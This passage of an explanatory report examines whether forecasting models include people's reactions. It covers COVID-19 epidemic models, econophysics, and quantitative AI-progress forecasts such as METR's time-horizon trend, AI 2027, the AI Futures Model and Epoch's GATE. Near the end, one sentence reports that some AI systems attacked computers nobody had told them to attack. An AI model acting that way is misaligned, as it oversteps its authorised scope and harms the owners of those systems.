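The best model depended on the task. The group model forecast best overall, but the mobility model came first in more places, six in all. In three of those, its lead over the group model could have been due to chance. The formula model did not come first in any row of the table, but it and the mobility model reproduced the size and timing of peaks better than the group model did.

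Mobility data have a weakness in forecasting because people's future movements have to be assumed. Gozzi and colleagues assumed that movements would stay as they were in the latest week. The two endogenous models avoid this assumption, but what they treat as a change in behavior may be something else, such as a delay in reporting deaths.

All three models included behavior, so the comparison does not show how much adding it improves forecasts. They consistently beat two simpler methods that fitted growth curves to the data. The tests used corrected death counts, which forecasters in 2020 did not have.

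### When the response itself changes

A model that includes caution can still fail if people's caution changes. In *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha studied 103 countries and US states with a model in which people become less active as daily deaths rise. In the typical place, deaths at first grew by about 12% a day, and this growth rate fell to about zero within 30 days. The model reproduced this slowdown well.

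The model produced only one peak, followed by a slow decline, while many places had a steep fall and then a second or third wave. Matching the later data required adding large unexplained changes in transmission, which grew over time. In California, daily deaths and transmission moved closely together during the early months but showed little apparent relationship afterward.

*Fatigue, seasons, and variants* (Clement 2021) describes how Andrew Atkeson revised his models over the first year of the pandemic. In March 2020 he used a standard model that left out behavioral responses, which implied that over 20% of Americans could be infected at the same time after a lockdown ended. That model overestimated the spread, but his first behavioral model made later waves much too small because its simulated people reacted too quickly and strongly to any change in deaths.

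Atkeson then added a delay of about 30 days between symptoms and reported deaths, so that people reacted to outdated information. He also added seasonal changes in transmission, a more infectious variant and "pandemic fatigue", which weakened people's response to a given number of deaths. With all of these, the model closely matched deaths in the United States and the United Kingdom. Seasonal changes and the delay were enough to explain the first wave and the quiet summer of 2020, but the model could not reproduce the large winter waves without fatigue.

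The strength of people's response, estimated from spring data, did not stay the same. The Lucas critique describes this kind of shift in a parameter when policy changes, but here the cause may have been boredom or better knowledge of the risks.

The evidence for fatigue is also indirect. Atkeson chose the model's parameters by trial and error, and said other forces might explain the data equally well. Phone records did not show the changes in activity that the model implied. Fatigue in the model began at about the time two vaccines proved successful, so people may have relaxed, or otherwise changed their behavior, because of that news.

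Atkeson deliberately left vaccines out of his forecast for the following two years. The forecast projected 1.25 million US deaths by February 2023, with a severe wave in late spring 2021. The actual total was about 1.1 million, but deaths fell in the spring of 2021 as vaccination spread, and many of the later deaths came from variants that the model did not include.

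## Whether outside modelers miss these responses more than specialists

The first epidemic model by Andrew Atkeson, an economist, left out voluntary caution, which fits the complaint that outsiders forget that people react. But the best-known projection from the Imperial College team behind Report 9 left it out too, and the team's leader, Neil Ferguson, had been modeling outbreaks since at least 2001. Most of the evidence on whether outsiders miss these responses more than specialists consists of cases like these and specialists' complaints about newcomers.

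### Why outsiders might miss them

Physicists learn to explain large systems, such as a gas, from the interactions of many simple parts. Gas molecules don't respond to forecasts. Farmer, Shubik and Smith, who want physicists to work on economics, wrote in *Is Economics the Next Physical Science?* (2005) that the most fundamental difference between a physical system and an economy is that people think, plan and act strategically.

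Cosma Shalizi, who moved from statistical physics to statistics, thinks physicists' training makes this easy to forget. He explains in the blog post *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007) that very different materials behave alike near a phase transition, such as the point where a liquid becomes a gas. Physicists can therefore study that point with absurdly simple models, and they may come to expect that the details of the parts never matter much. He says they bring "a drastically impoverished notion of bodies" to economics, but admits that his account of their habits is amateur sociology without evidence.

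Newcomers may not know which relationships have already failed. An economist learns as a student that the Phillips curve broke down, but a physicist who plots inflation against unemployment for the first time might find a similar line and trust it.

Physicists' models of wealth illustrate both problems. People in these models meet in random pairs, like colliding particles, and a coin toss decides who takes a fixed share of the other's money. If the share is 25%, someone with $200 who meets someone with $100 either wins $25 or loses $50. In *Emergent Statistical Wealth Distributions in Simple Monetary Exchange Models*, the economist Thomas Lux objects that people with any dislike of risk would rather stay out of such a "burglar economy". He also points out that the physicists had unknowingly reinvented a process that the sociologist John Angle published in 1986.

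So a social scientist had made the same omission first, and it mattered less than one might expect. Lux describes a model by Silver, Slud and Takamoto in which people trade only when they want to, and it produces the same type of wealth distribution as the burglar economy. Voluntary choice would probably matter much more for predicting how people would respond to a wealth tax.

### The econophysics dispute

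Lux was also one of four economists who criticized econophysics, the study of economies with methods from physics, in a widely discussed paper, *Worrying trends in econophysics* (Gallegati, Keen and colleagues, 2006). They complained that physicists did not know the economics literature, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal laws in too many places, and built models that covered exchange but ignored production. Shalizi notes that the four were about as sympathetic to econophysics as economists get, which makes their criticism more credible.

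The paper is weaker support for the premise than it may seem, because none of its four complaints is that physicists forget that people react. The complaint about the literature comes closest, since that literature includes the Lucas critique, but a physicist could ignore economics journals and still notice that traders respond to prices.

The physicist Joseph McCauley replied in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"* that economics textbooks were no guide to real markets, and that physicists should study economists' work mainly to avoid repeating their mistakes. He proposed that economics students take statistical physics and cell biology, and that departments cut classes in micro- and macroeconomics to make room. But he agreed that physicists expected universal laws too readily. He was also aware of reflexivity, since he thought Soros was right about markets, but he said that nobody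 yet knew how to put Soros's ideas into mathematics.

Farmer and colleagues had observed that prices remain hard to predict even though orders to buy tend to follow other orders to buy for weeks. Walstad (2006) answered in a letter to *Physics Today*, *On the merits of mathematical models*, that traders exploit any predictable price movement until little of it is left. This is a good explanation of why prices are hard to predict, but Farmer and colleagues had already considered people's reactions. They had concluded that traders must somehow adjust their behavior collectively, and were puzzled about how. Walstad also thought that mainstream economists shared the physicists' fault of treating people as "mathematical Tinkertoys".

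Ormerod (2016), another of the four economists, wrote in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* that economists still did not accept physicists' work because the physicists were unfamiliar with economics and used weak statistics.

### Specialists who left responses out

*Big Thinkers, Big Data, and "Flawed" Economics*, a column in The Fiscal Times, illustrates the complaint by saying that people, unlike the objects physicists study, won't stand still and let a brick hit them. It adds that old-fashioned economic models had the same flaw. If a policy stimulated the economy by lowering real wages, the workers in those models could not undo its effect by demanding a raise.

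Lucas criticized leading economists. In a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), he objects to how economists had used "most of the major econometric models", which experienced modelers had built.

Later economists made expectations central to their models, but physicists accuse them of modeling those expectations wrongly. *Econophysics* (Europhysics News, 2019) criticizes mainstream economists for assuming that people were rational calculators with infinite foresight. It also notes that in 2003, five years before the financial crisis, Lucas declared the problem of preventing depressions solved.

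Public health specialists also simplified behavior. According to *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026), an influential COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation assumed that everyone would comply equally with distancing policies.

Some outside modelers included behavioral responses that specialists left out. Atkeson and colleagues report that economists' COVID-19 models often differ from epidemiologists' because the economists include equations for how people react. This direct comparison of the two professions counts against the premise that outsiders miss these responses more than specialists, though Atkeson and colleagues are economists describing their own contribution.

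| Model | Modelers' background | Response in the model? | Reason for any omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy models that Lucas criticized | Economists | Only with fixed parameters | They assumed people would keep reacting as before |
| Wealth as random exchange | A sociologist, then physicists | No | They modeled people like colliding particles |
| Minority game | Physicists | Yes | – |
| CDC Ebola projection, 2014 | Public health agency; the lead author is a health economist | Not in the headline figure | Conditional question |
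| Report 9, 2020 | Epidemiology group; its leader trained in physics | To official measures only | Conditional question |
| Atkeson's model of March 2020 | Economist | No | He used the standard epidemic model |
| Atkeson and colleagues' later model | Economists | Yes | – |
| Weitz and colleagues, 2020 | The lead author trained in physics | Yes | – |

These well-known cases aren't a representative sample, because people are more likely to remember a famous failure than a sensible model that nobody disputed. Still, the outsiders in them weren't consistently less careful than the specialists. An outsider's original field may matter more, since economists expect people to respond to incentives, though that doesn't explain Atkeson's first model.

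A "yes" in the table also doesn't mean the response is realistic. Shalizi objects that psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people choose in competitive situations, and that the results look nothing like the strategies in the minority game.

### Who counts as an outsider

Ferguson is an outsider by training, with a doctorate in theoretical physics, but he had worked in epidemiology for about two decades before COVID-19. Modelers in economics can be just as hard to classify as outsiders or specialists. Farmer and colleagues note that Irving Fisher, a founder of modern economic theory, originally trained as a physicist.

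Some economists who modeled COVID-19 were also specialists of a kind. ANZ bluenotes' *Why relations between economists and epidemiologists have been testy* concedes that "dabblers" produced some of the economists' models, but notes that economic epidemiology is decades old.

Publication records offer a more workable test than degrees. In *What We Should Learn From Pandemic Publishing*, Sikdar, Venturini and colleagues (2024) counted authors as outbreak scientists if they had published at least one paper on outbreaks or infectious disease epidemiology from 2015 to 2019. The others had published only on different subjects in those years or not at all. By this test Ferguson is a specialist and Atkeson presumably an outsider. But the test is lenient, since a physicist who wrote one such paper in 2016 would count as an outbreak scientist.

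### Reasons for leaving a response out

The complaint fits only modelers who never thought of the response, and some had a reason for leaving it out.

Even modelers who specialize in behavior omit much of it. *Behavioral change models for infectious disease transmission* (Jo, Sharbayta and Buonomo, 2026) reviews 216 models, of which only 36 include barriers to caution, such as its cost or people's fatigue, and only 25 include social norms. It identifies the shortage of social and behavioral data as a main challenge, which forces modelers to simplify.

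D'Agnese, Melegaro and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *A systematic review of COVID-19 epidemic models with endogenous human behaviour*. The 128 models they reviewed all included a feedback between the epidemic and behavior, but the modelers seldom used data on behavior to set its strength and more often inferred it from the course of the epidemic. Most other COVID-19 modelers took behavior from outside their models or left it out. D'Agnese and colleagues suggest that they did so because they were in a hurry, some models with feedback were too complicated, and such models seemed harder to explain to officials. They also think these methods may not yet be standard in most research groups that respond to outbreaks, which would mean that even specialists lack some of the relevant knowledge.

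Other modelers leave out behavior to see how much they can explain without it. Farmer and colleagues describe "zero-intelligence" models, in which traders place orders more or less at random, within limits such as their budgets. Some of these models match data from the London Stock Exchange surprisingly well. Since the simulated traders have no strategy, a match suggests that the pattern may come from the market's rules rather than from traders' strategies.

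A simplification that works for one question can fail for another. Farmer and colleagues also suggest, based on physics-style models, that rewarding traders for placing "patient" orders, which don't trade immediately, could make prices less volatile. But traders would change how they place orders in response to the reward, and a model that takes the rate of orders as given cannot predict by how much. The Lucas critique applies here even though the modelers knew what they had left out.

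The CDC and Imperial teams had yet another reason to leave out behavioral responses, since their projections were deliberately conditional. The omissions followed from the question the teams chose and were not oversights.

### What a fair comparison would need

A search found no study comparing how often outsiders and specialists include behavioral responses in their models, though one may exist. The reviews by Jo and colleagues and by D'Agnese and colleagues can't provide this comparison because they cover only models that included behavior.

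Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues (2026) used a better sample in *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*. They collected 105 models applied to Belgium, whether or not these included behavior. Only half did, even counting compliance with official rules as behavior. So if half of outsiders' models left out behavior, that alone would not make outsiders worse than average.

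Researchers would also have to compare models of the same type. In Belgium, models that simulated how the disease spreads were the most likely to include behavior. Suppose 80% of such models include it and 20% of purely statistical models do, whoever builds them. If 70% of specialists' models simulate the spread but only 30% of outsiders' do, 62% of specialists' models will include behavior and 38% of outsiders' will. The gap would come entirely from the types of model they chose.

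The people classifying the models should not know who built them. They would need to record whether the response in each model is omitted, taken from outside data or endogenous. They would also need to ask the modelers for their reasons, because modelers may leave behavior out of a paper by oversight or by choice. They would have to check the models' accuracy too, since including a badly estimated response can make a model less accurate than omitting it.

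If 50% of specialists' models and 35% of outsiders' included behavioral responses, researchers would need about 170 models from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Belgium alone doesn't have enough models, but a larger study seems feasible. Jeroen Baas and his coauthors used a database of 720,801 authors to examine which scientific fields had contributed to COVID-19 research.

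### Questions to ask any modeler

A reader usually can't tell from a modeler's degree whether the modeler considered people's reactions. These questions are more useful:

- If the outcome were twice as bad, would anyone in the model act differently? If not, the model has no response to conditions.
- What were people reacting to when you collected the data? An estimate from a mild flu season or a temporary tax cut may not apply to a deadly epidemic or a permanent cut.
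- Who will see the result, and what could they do about it? For a private forecast the answer may be "nobody who matters", which is a perfectly good reason to ignore responses to the forecast.
- Why did you leave the response out? "We had no data" should lead to a wider range of results, while "we assumed no change" should appear next to the headline number.
- How strong would the response have to be to change your conclusion? A modeler who can't estimate the response can still try several strengths, including ones that amplify the outcome.
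- Has anyone in this field relied on the same relationship before, and did it hold when conditions or policies changed? An outsider may have to ask a specialist, and a specialist may have to look outside the field.

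## Which responses quantitative models of AI progress include

Several of the best-known quantitative models of AI progress include the effect of AI speeding up the research that improves it. But these models rarely include reactions from the people who fund, conduct, regulate or oppose that research. Most forecasters either project spending and staffing in advance or extend a past trend, which assumes that people will keep doing whatever sustained it. The main exception is a model by the research organization Epoch AI, in which investment depends on expected earnings from AI.

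### Extending a trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take human experts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the AI several times on each task and fits a curve for its chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

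If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

METR found that this formula fitted models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours in a year.

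The trend describes work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

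The formula's only input is the date. D already reflects whatever investors, companies and governments did while METR's data accumulated, just as a contact rate estimated from ten winters of flu data reflects parents' caution. The forecast will hold if investors, companies and governments keep acting in ways that produce the same growth.

Some evidence suggests that D depends on what companies choose to do. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but from 2024 it doubled about twice as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a likely cause is that companies began to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He didn't expect them to keep increasing that computing power at the same pace. If he is right, a change in company strategy roughly halved D, and another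 change could raise it again.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Building on METR's trend, they forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods starts from the 80% time horizon of early 2025, which was 15 minutes, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for such a system. Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was 10 years.

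With 2,000 working hours in a year, 10 years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. At their central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 73 months. But Lifland thought it equally likely that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months,

and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Their model then shortens both times by letting AI speed up research, and adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough.

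Their other method first estimates when AI will master a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. It then adds time for AI to gain the other abilities that real work requires, such as handling very large codebases and working without feedback.

Nearly all of Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates concern what AI can do and how fast it improves. They covered governments and companies in one line, assuming "no government or self-imposed slowdown". They also assumed no large catastrophes and no serious disruption to supply chains.

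### Compute and staff as projected series

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a more elaborate one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better software achieves the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

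Software improves through research, which needs people, AI systems and computing power for experiments. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding. Later it also develops "research taste", the judgment to pick good experiments and learn from them. Research then speeds up, which raises effective compute further.

This loop is amplifying, but it runs mostly through technology and doesn't require anyone in the model to decide to spend more because AI has improved. The forecasters projected the leading company's computing power and human workforce in advance. They expect growth to slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that both inputs grow more slowly in the model's later years.

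The model allows for investors running short of money or enthusiasm, but only on a schedule set in advance. If AI turned out to be half as useful as expected in 2027, the model's investors would still pay for the same chips in 2028. An epidemic model that takes people's movements from phone records has the same limitation.

A simpler version by Thomas Kwa makes it easier to see how much depends on these schedules. As METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains, Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. The core of his model is

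R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β),

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v).

R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that remain, so each gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labor as before, which is twice as much when AI has automated half of the tasks and 100 times as much at 99%. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research output rises with added labor and computing power, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises from there.

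The third equation completes a feedback loop in which better software raises f and a higher f speeds up work on software. Labor (L) and computing power (C) are not part of this loop. Kwa assumes that labor doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then slows from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. In the median simulation, AI has automated 99% of AI research by 2032.

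Suppose α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, both within Kwa's ranges. Raising automation from 50% to 99% multiplies research output by 50^0.2, or about 2.2. One year of the assumed growth in computing power contributes almost as much, multiplying output by 2.6^0.7, or about 1.95, and someone has to pay for that growth every year. Kwa notes that neither his model nor the AI Futures Model tracks how AI affects the wider economy and how that in turn affects AI.

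The AI Futures Project has revised its model or its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo cut his from 5.5 months to 4, which helped move his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

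In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, thought that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the current uplift were 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, reaching 20 would take almost four years.

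The other method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue depends on what customers decide to buy, so the model includes a kind of behavior, but only as a measure of what AI can do. If customers turned against AI and revenue stalled, the estimated date would be later because AI would seem further from the goal, but the company's supply of chips in the model would not change.

The forecasters had not updated their projections of computing power and staff since December. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, said in August that he now expected more capital spending on AI than he had in December. If investors planned to spend more because AI had improved, the fixed projections had, within eight months, left out a response that amplifies AI progress.

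In November, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate and combined them with several simpler extrapolations. All the forecasters now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

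Frequent re-estimation can keep a forecast close to recent events, as Lucas said of the economic forecasters of the 1970s. It does not show whether the model could predict what companies would do under a new law, because the law would change the decisions behind the projected series. The August version can simulate a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development, but the user must still decide how much computing power companies would have left after looking for ways around the policy.

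### Investment that depends on returns

Forecasters used effective compute for years before the AI Futures Model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much would be needed to match the human brain, and gave a median date of 2050 for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His model included how automation speeds up AI research.

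With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Some of the extra computing power probably came from investors who spent more because they saw AI improving, although cheaper chips would have the same effect.

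Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment endogenous. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more of the economy's tasks. Automation raises output, some of which can be reinvested in chips and research. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with Epoch's median settings.

In GATE, a single "social planner" decides at each moment how to divide the economy's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as factories. The planner spends a dollar on chips only if the future consumption it makes possible is worth more, after discounting for the delay, than consuming that dollar now. If a user assumes that automation needs less computing power, chips become a better investment and the planner's spending plan changes. The same assumption would not change the spending path in the AI Futures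 Model or in Kwa's model.

GATE also makes it expensive to grow too fast. Adding an amount I to a stock of ordinary capital K costs

I + a × I² / (2K),

where a is roughly the number of years over which the stock can double without serious difficulty. If K is 100 and a is 1, adding 10 costs 10.5, while adding 100 costs 150. Chips have a similar penalty. So when AI becomes more profitable the planner responds, but spreads the spending over time.

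This structure partly addresses the Lucas critique. If a user adds a tax on AI hardware, the planner makes a new plan that accounts for the tax, so no one has to guess a new path for spending. The result still depends on parameters such as how much people value consumption now over consumption later and how research spending translates into better software. Epoch says there is very limited evidence for many of these values. As in economic models built on "deep" parameters, deriving investment from an optimization does not guarantee that real investment will follow it.

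### What one planner leaves out

In the basic version of GATE, the planner has perfect foresight and knows from the beginning how much computing power it will take to automate each share of the economy. Investors therefore never overestimate AI, so the model can't produce a boom that ends when they discover they were too optimistic. Because it has only one planner, the model also excludes races between companies, crowded trades and forced sales.

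Epoch chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. It acknowledges that this probably makes investment in research too high, because the planner counts everyone's benefits from a discovery, while a company that pays for research loses some of the benefit to rivals who copy its results. An optional add-on corrects for this by making the planner underestimate how productive research is.

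But the planner in this add-on makes one plan based on the wrong returns and never revises it, even as research proves more productive than expected. The add-on may make the level of investment more realistic, but it removes one of the ways investors would react to events.

But competition could also increase spending. A company may pay for a larger data center mainly to stay ahead of a rival, even if both would be better off spending less. So it's hard to say whether replacing the planner with competing companies would slow AI progress or speed it up.

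Another add-on gives the planner uncertain beliefs about automation. It starts with several possible curves relating computing power to the share of tasks that AI can automate. These agree at first, but all except one level off before AI can do everything. When automation passes the point where a curve levels off, the planner discards that curve and divides its probability among the others in proportion to their own:

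new probability = old probability / (total old probability of the surviving curves).

Suppose the planner gives a 40% chance to full automation, 30% to a halt at half of all tasks, and 30% to a halt at 80%. The chance of full automation rises to 40/70, or 57%, once AI has automated more than half of the tasks, and to 100% once it has automated more than 80%.

This is reflexive in a limited sense. The planner's beliefs determine how much it invests, the investment produces larger AI models, and these models provide the evidence that changes its beliefs. A more doubtful planner invests less and so takes longer to find out that it was wrong.

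However, Epoch assumes that the true curve always reaches full automation, so the evidence can only make the planner more confident. The add-on can model investors who hesitate before committing, but not those who commit and later lose confidence. In Soros's account of a boom, by contrast, early success strengthens a mistaken belief until the trend reverses. A version of GATE in which the true curve could level off would better test what disappointed investors might do.

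### Companies, governments and the public

Epoch lists the lack of strategic behavior as one of GATE's main limitations. The model cannot show whether a company with few competitors would hold back a powerful system or release it early. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates, although Epoch hopes to add competing companies and markets.

Users can represent regulation by capping the size of training runs, to imitate a limit on advanced AI, or by taxing hardware, to slow the growth of computing power. The planner adjusts to these rules, but the model has no government that changes them in response to what the planner does. If automation put half the workforce out of a job, the cap would stay where the user had set it. The limitations section mentions regulation only as a possible future addition, in the form of rules that restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyer or judge.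 It doesn't mention elections, protests or public opposition.

The AI 2027 team has explored governments' choices through tabletop exercises in which players act out a crisis. The exercises begin in April 2027 of the scenario, partly because the team thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone built an automated research engineer, but expected major governments to consider extreme moves after that. Most exercises end with superintelligence, but the events leading there vary a lot, and in some the governments do almost nothing. Such exercises are better suited to finding reactions that a modeler might have overlooked than to estimating how likely each reaction is.

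The table compares how five models or forecasts treat five kinds of response. "Slowdown excluded" means the forecasters say they assume no such slowdown. "Partly excluded" means this assumption covers the response only if it leads a government or an AI company to slow down, and not if, for example, customers stop using AI. "Omitted" means neither the model nor a stated assumption covers the response.

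| Model or forecast | Investment | Company strategy | Regulation | Public opposition | Reaction to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon trend | Implicit in past trend | Implicit in past trend | Implicit in past trend | Implicit in past trend | Implicit in past trend |
| AI 2027 timelines forecast | Exogenous | Slowdown excluded | Slowdown excluded | Partly excluded | Partly excluded |
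| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Exogenous | Slowdown excluded | Slowdown excluded; users can reduce computing power | Slowdown excluded | Slowdown excluded |
| Kwa's eight-parameter model | Exogenous | Slowdown excluded | Slowdown excluded | Partly excluded | Partly excluded |
| GATE | Endogenous, with one planner | Omitted | Exogenous caps and taxes | Omitted | Omitted |

GATE's entry for investment is the only endogenous one in the table. The last column has no endogenous entries, although AI companies, investors and officials can read all of these public forecasts.

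### Omitting a response and assuming it away

A modeler omits a response by leaving it out of the equations, while a forecaster conditions on its absence by saying the forecast applies only if the response does not happen. The same model can produce forecasts with or without that condition, so a reader has to check both the equations and what the forecaster claims.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about whether it was forecasting when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nothing held them back. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some explicitly assumed the opposite.

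They decided to make all later forecasts "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were. Stating the condition is a clear improvement, as it was for the flood warnings, but the earlier forecasts remain hard to score. If a government had stopped a training run in March 2026, nobody could have said whether the December forecast covered that case.

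The April 2025 forecast has a similar ambiguity. It assumed no government slowdown, but its final "all-things-considered" dates also reflected "geopolitics and macroeconomics". These are compatible, since a war scare might lead a government to spend more on AI, and a recession could cut investment without anyone intending a slowdown. But a reader can't tell how much of the gap between Lifland's model results of 2027 and 2028 and his overall median of 2030 came from such events.

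Even the August wording is ambiguous in some cases. The model's projected series already allow for slower growth in investment, so the forecast includes limits set by investors but excludes limits set by governments. If share prices crashed and companies canceled half of their data centers, a critic could say that the forecast had failed, while a defender could say that progress was no longer as fast as was technically feasible. The forecasters could settle this in advance by publishing the spending path with the date and stating how far spending can fall before the forecast no longer applies.

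Conditions of this kind also exclude only the responses that would slow AI down, so an amplifying response could still make the forecast wrong. A government might read that superintelligence is two years away and pay for more chips, or a forecast might persuade investors to put more money into the leading company. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" includes such efforts, but the projected series were not meant to show the most that anyone could spend.

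Readers can easily overlook a forecast's condition, as they did with Report 9. The full title of the November update ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", while the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" appears in parentheses in the text. The conditional and unconditional probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The chance of reaching the milestone by then is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

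Lifland and colleagues hope that people will react to their forecast. The same post calls for the whole industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development, followed by an international agreement. They therefore want the early date to be self-defeating, much as the CDC wanted its Ebola projection to be. If companies did pause, the forecast's condition would no longer hold, so the date would go untested. Other parts of the forecast could still be checked, such as how much AI was speeding up research before the pause.

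### Adjustments outside the models

Forecasters can account for a response that a model omits by adjusting the model's results afterward. The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's results and each forecaster's overall view, so readers can see what the forecasters adjusted for.

In December 2025 Lifland put his own median for an Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030. His main reasons were unknown mistakes and limitations in the model, and a possible slowdown from a shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's date for a superhuman coder, from December 2028 to 2030, and he thought the later date was holding up better. But he expected faster progress than the model did after an Automated Coder. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that point from 43% to 60%, mostly because AI might also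 automate chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He was struck by how much AI had improved in five years, but thought learning on the job and learning from little data might be real obstacles. He was also nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and had private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates.

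In August, Lifland gave the same two main reasons for lengthening his timeline. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of a separate calculation, based on how closely the world was tracking the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group's August estimate was 70–90%. This measured pace reflects people's reactions so far, since anything that delayed AI would have lowered it. But extrapolating it assumes that people will react the same way when AI is much more capable.

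Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The clearest case of a forecaster correcting for people's behavior was his higher forecast for capital spending, which implied earlier dates.

The other main reasons are technical. A forecaster who adds two years for "unknown limitations" may be allowing for a political backlash without saying so, but nobody else can check how much of the two years the backlash accounts for. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that no government intervention will slow AI down, which is a good reason not to adjust for it. That reason does not apply to investors, because the forecasts still depend on how much they will spend, and a fixed series cannot show how they would react to a year of disappointing results.

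## How AI companies, governments and investors have responded to AI forecasts

US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for AI progress to slow down. Over the same period, AI improved quickly, and some AI systems attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. Executives and officials had these developments to react to as well as forecasts, so their responses are not clear evidence that forecasts of fast progress are starting to defeat themselves.

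### Anthropic's delay

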